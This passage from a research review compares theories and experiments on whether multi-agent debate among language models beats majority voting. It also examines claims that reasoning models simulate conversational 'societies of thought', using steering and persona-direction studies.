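Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite theoretical conclusion. They assume that each response reflects an underlying concept, meaning an interpretation of the task, and that agents use the responses to infer which concept is right. With only two concepts, Bayes' theorem gives

(odds of the right concept after reading) = (odds before) × product over responses of P(response given the right concept) / P(response given the wrong concept)

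Suppose the right and wrong concepts start at even odds. Two responses give the wrong answer, and each favours the wrong concept by 1.5 to 1. A third gives a careful argument that favours the right concept by 6 to 1. A vote would go two to one for the wrong answer. Combining the three responses gives odds of 6 / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 2.7 to 1, for the right concept, so an agent that weighs the arguments this way should change its mind. If the third response favoured the right concept by only 2 to 1, the wrong concept would come out ahead.

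The theories differ mainly in what an agent learns from a response.

| | Choi and colleagues | Hu, Tan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of reading a response | Adds one count to its final answer | Shifts belief towards the concept that best explains the whole response |
| Key condition | An agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads | At least one first response fits the right concept better than any other |
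| Independence | Agents with the same beliefs draw their answers separately | Responses are independent once the concept is fixed |
| Conclusion | Expected correctness stays level | Debate is more accurate than the first vote |

Hu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not be independent if they copy each other or share strong biases. Copies of one model do share biases, and agents in a debate read each other's answers. The theory also assumes that agents can tell a good argument from a bad one.

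Their own experiments, which used models to judge other answers, gave mixed results. Across four models on each of three benchmarks, debate scored higher than majority voting in nine of twelve comparisons, though many differences were small. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained about 4 points on LLMBar, which tests how well a model judges whether answers follow instructions. But Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76.6% to 72.2%.

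The theories are compatible because they describe different conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a neutral regime, in which agents only redistribute what they already know, and a corrective one, in which an agent has a correct and informative response. The paper's system lets a leader answer alone and consults other agents only if the leader's word probabilities show uncertainty.

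Zhu and colleagues instead changed how much each answer counts. They trained agents to state confidence that matched their accuracy and to consider each other's confidence. In the earlier example with counts of 3 and 2, suppose three of the five answers are right and each right answer counts double. The counts become 9 (3 + 6) and 4 (2 + 2), and the probability of a right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.69. Combined with a more varied set of first answers, this method beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. The theory assumes that all agents have the same parameters, so debate can in principle improve on voting without any agent being specialised.

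### Equal numbers of answers

Three agents that debate for three rounds produce nine answers, so a fairer control is a vote among nine independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compares debate with this control in 23 models, nearly all small. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Task | One agent | Vote among nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
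| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |

Debate beat one agent on every task except arithmetic, where scores were already high. It did not reliably beat nine votes on any of the four tasks, and voting won by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the agents took each other's answers as input. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and barely changed in later rounds.

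Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that made debate look worse than it was. Long debates sometimes filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before the researchers enlarged the windows and by 0.1 points afterwards.

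### Removing the messages

Debating agents could also outperform a single agent because they have the chance to revise their answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with teams of ten identical agents that answered in three rounds. The agents read each other's reasoning in one condition, reasoning about unrelated problems in another, and only their own previous answer in a third. All three conditions ended with a vote. The teams answered difficult versions of GSM8K and MMLU and were scored on the percentage they got correct.

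| Model and test | Each other's reasoning | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

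This amounts to ablating the messages between agents and replacing them in two different ways. Agents that saw only their own answers scored higher than debating agents in all six cases, and agents that read unrelated reasoning did so in five. For Qwen and Ministral, the better of the two replacements significantly outperformed debate on both tests. A single Qwen agent with one attempt scored 25.6% on GSM-Hard, so comparing debate only with that score would have made it look very effective.

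Individual agents sometimes corrected their mistakes during debates. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents with a wrong answer switched to the right one 18.8% of the time, while those with a right answer abandoned it 6.9% of the time. But agents that saw only their own answers could also correct mistakes, so these rates do not show that reading other agents' answers helped.

Ministral's results show that a team may choose a wrong answer even when one of its agents has the right one. On GSM-Hard, at least one agent had the right answer for 53.0% of problems, but the team chose it for only 20.7%. Agents with the right answer gave it up 70.0% of the time after reading the others' responses. Hu, Tan and colleagues' theory requires agents to recognise good reasoning, and these agents often did not.

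### Case-by-case comparisons

Averages could hide problems on which debate is especially useful. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) gave two models the same problems under three methods: a single answer, a vote among three answers, and a debate between two agents with a moderator. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens per problem. Debate was the best method in only one of four combinations of model and dataset. On MuSiQue's multi-step questions, Llama's accuracy was 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with voting, but debate used several times as many tokens because voting stayed far below the limit.

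If someone could always pick a method that gave the right answer, accuracy on MuSiQue would rise by about 14 points over the best single method. Picking the correct answer from repeated runs of a single method would also produce a gap by chance, so this figure doesn't show that the methods suit different problems.

Debate changed Llama's vote from wrong to right on 47 of the 300 MuSiQue questions and from right to wrong on 37. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi state that 66% of the helpful cases began with a unanimous but wrong vote. Their detailed results for Llama imply 17 of 47, or 36%, and the figure reaches 66% only if votes that split two to one are included. Either way, disagreement between the first answers did not reliably identify the questions on which debate would help. It was better at identifying questions on which debate was unlikely to do harm, since debate spoiled a correct result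 in only 2 of the 74 cases where all three answers differed.

### Mixed teams and personas

Different models have different parameters, so they are better candidates for specialised team members than copies of one model are. Ferreira and colleagues found that teams of different models corrected 63.7% of wrong first-round majority answers, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. One likely reason is that a wrong majority among copies more often reflects an error the model tends to repeat.

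But for 80 teams of three different models, debate was still 1.04 points less accurate than a vote among nine independent answers from the same models. Teams of strong models averaged 93.7% accuracy and teams of weak ones 75.6%. Some weaker teams beat their best member by 10 points or more, but voting produced even larger gains in those cases. Mixing models therefore helped mainly because their errors differed, which does not require the models to do different jobs.

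Personas usually reduced accuracy in debates. Ferreira and colleagues wrote character descriptions, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and chose sets of three that varied in how similarly each model represented them. Even three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA, compared with debate without personas. More varied sets lowered it slightly less on some tasks. The loss in accuracy therefore came from adopting personas rather than from their diversity. It was smaller for more capable models, so the result may not apply to the strongest ones.

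Choi and colleagues found one possible exception. With personas such as a doctor and a psychologist, the best version of debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. On GSM8K, the best version of debate with personas scored 89.0%, compared with 93.7% for voting. Neither study swapped the personas between different models, which would have shown whether a model suited its role.

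Agents can also disagree mostly in tone. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had two or three agents discuss 50 opinion questions with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the team, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet their final choice matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. This shows that an agent can sound critical without changing its own position or any other agent's. The questions have no correct answers, so the study does not measure whether the discussion was useful.

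### Societies of thought

Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this reasoning often resembles a conversation between people with different personalities and expertise, and that the resemblance helps explain why these models reason well. They describe a dialogue simulated within one model, without arguing that the model contains separate modules, and take no position on whether this is better seen as a simulated group or as one mind simulating a group.

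Kim and colleagues collected the reasoning that two reasoning models and four ordinary models wrote out for 8,262 problems. They mainly compared related models, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four conversational behaviours in each text. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1 was more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to show repeated questions and answers (by 35 percentage points), shifts of perspective (21 points) and reconciliation of views (19 points). The differences between QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B were even larger.

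Adjusting for length makes it less likely that reasoning models showed these behaviours only because they wrote more. But the definitions count some ordinary self-correction as conversation. For example, they class "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, although one person working alone might write it.

Gemini also divided each text into perspectives and described their personalities and expertise. It found five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on one chemistry problem, including a sceptical verifier. To test this method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates. Gemini assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers, 76% when there were three and 69% when there were four. Every debate had at least two speakers, so the test measures how well Gemini separates real speakers, but not how often it finds several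 in a text by one author.

### Steering and training for conversation

Kim and colleagues then intervened in a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Feature 30939 is active on words such as "Oh!" that express surprise in conversation. They added this feature's direction to the model's activity at every word while it worked on 1,024 Countdown problems. Each problem requires an equation that reaches a target, such as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

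Adding feature 30939 raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. The controls were 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, each tested on 16 problems. Feature 30939 helped much more than the average feature in either group, and the conversational features helped about 4 points more than the non-conversational ones. This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning and that the improvement doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model.

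In another experiment, they trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps. Questions and conflicts of perspective became more common although nothing rewarded them directly. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined.

Before this training, the researchers also gave some models examples of dialogue and others examples of monologue, using the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps of training, the Qwen model given dialogues was right 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the one given monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. A Qwen model given no examples eventually caught up with the one given dialogues.

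The conversational format may not be the only cause. In the dialogue Kim and colleagues print, the speakers fail at first and then recalculate, while the monologue goes straight to the answer and checks it. A monologue with the same failures and corrections would separate the effect of conversation from that of learning to recover from mistakes.

### Testing the perspectives for specialisation

The training loss gives no reason to expect a separate component for each perspective. The reward in the Countdown experiment depended on the answer and its format, with no separate reward for an explorer or a verifier. A single loss can produce specialised parts, as it did in the 1991 mixture of experts, but each of those experts had its own parameters, which received their own gradients. Kim and colleagues identified perspectives in the text but did not link them to different parameters.

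Perspectives simulated within a single output are less isolated from each other than debating agents, which have separate contexts. The same parameters produce every word, and a passage attributed to the verifier can draw on everything already attributed to the solver, including the activations the model computed for that text.

The steering experiment added and subtracted a feature, which is not the same as ablating a perspective. Adding a feature tests whether it can improve performance, and subtracting it at every word pushes the model in the opposite direction, even where the feature was inactive. The effects were also broad, since adding feature 30939 increased all four conversational behaviours, along with checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Evidence for a specialised verifier would require something like a double dissociation between checking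 and generating new ideas.

Repeated sampling could also explain part of the improvement. Countdown answers are easy to check, so a model benefits from trying several equations. If each attempt has an independent 27.1% chance of success, a model that checks its answers perfectly would succeed 47% of the time with two attempts and 61% with three. The steered model's 54.8% lies between the two. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they compared behaviours, but they did not match the accuracy comparisons for tokens or attempts. A suitable control would give the unsteered model the same number of tokens for separate attempts.

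A researcher could also run a swap test by rewriting the conversation as a monologue, keeping every calculation and correction, and letting the model continue from there. If accuracy stayed the same, the model would not have needed the different voices. Reasoning models may still contain specialised neurons, like those Han and colleagues found in other language models, but a judge's division of the text does not identify them.

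### Personas as directions in activity

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked for something like these roles in the activity of four models. They chose eight personas, including a planner, a solver, an explorer and a verifier. For each persona, they instructed the model to act that way and then to avoid it, and took the difference in average activity as the persona's direction. They then measured how strongly the model's activity pointed in each direction as it reasoned. They call the resulting record a polylogue, but state that the term does not imply separate agents or voices.

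The eight directions overlapped considerably. Their effective rank, which would be 8 if they were all independent and equally important, ranged from 1.85 to 3.74. The solver and verifier directions were one of the closest pairs, with an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.75. This gives no support to a clean separation between the two, but it doesn't prove that the model solves and checks with the same parts, because the directions come from instructions to behave in a certain style.

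The directions were also weakly connected to the text. Another model labelled each paragraph with a persona, and Herrmann and colleagues checked whether the matching direction was the most active. In two of the four models, this method did no better than ranking the personas by how common they were. Measurements along the persona directions helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but not clearly more than measurements along random directions did.

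Finally, they used those predictions to decide which personas to strengthen or weaken in particular paragraphs. Accuracy on a harder version of MMLU rose from 62.3% to 64.5% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, from 63.3% to 64.1% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 44.4% to 48.8% in a Llama-based model. In Phi-4-reasoning, it fell from 53.0% to 38.5%. As in the experiment with feature 30939, steering changed performance, but the main comparison was with unsteered answers. Steering along random directions at the same strength would show how much of the effect depended on the personas.
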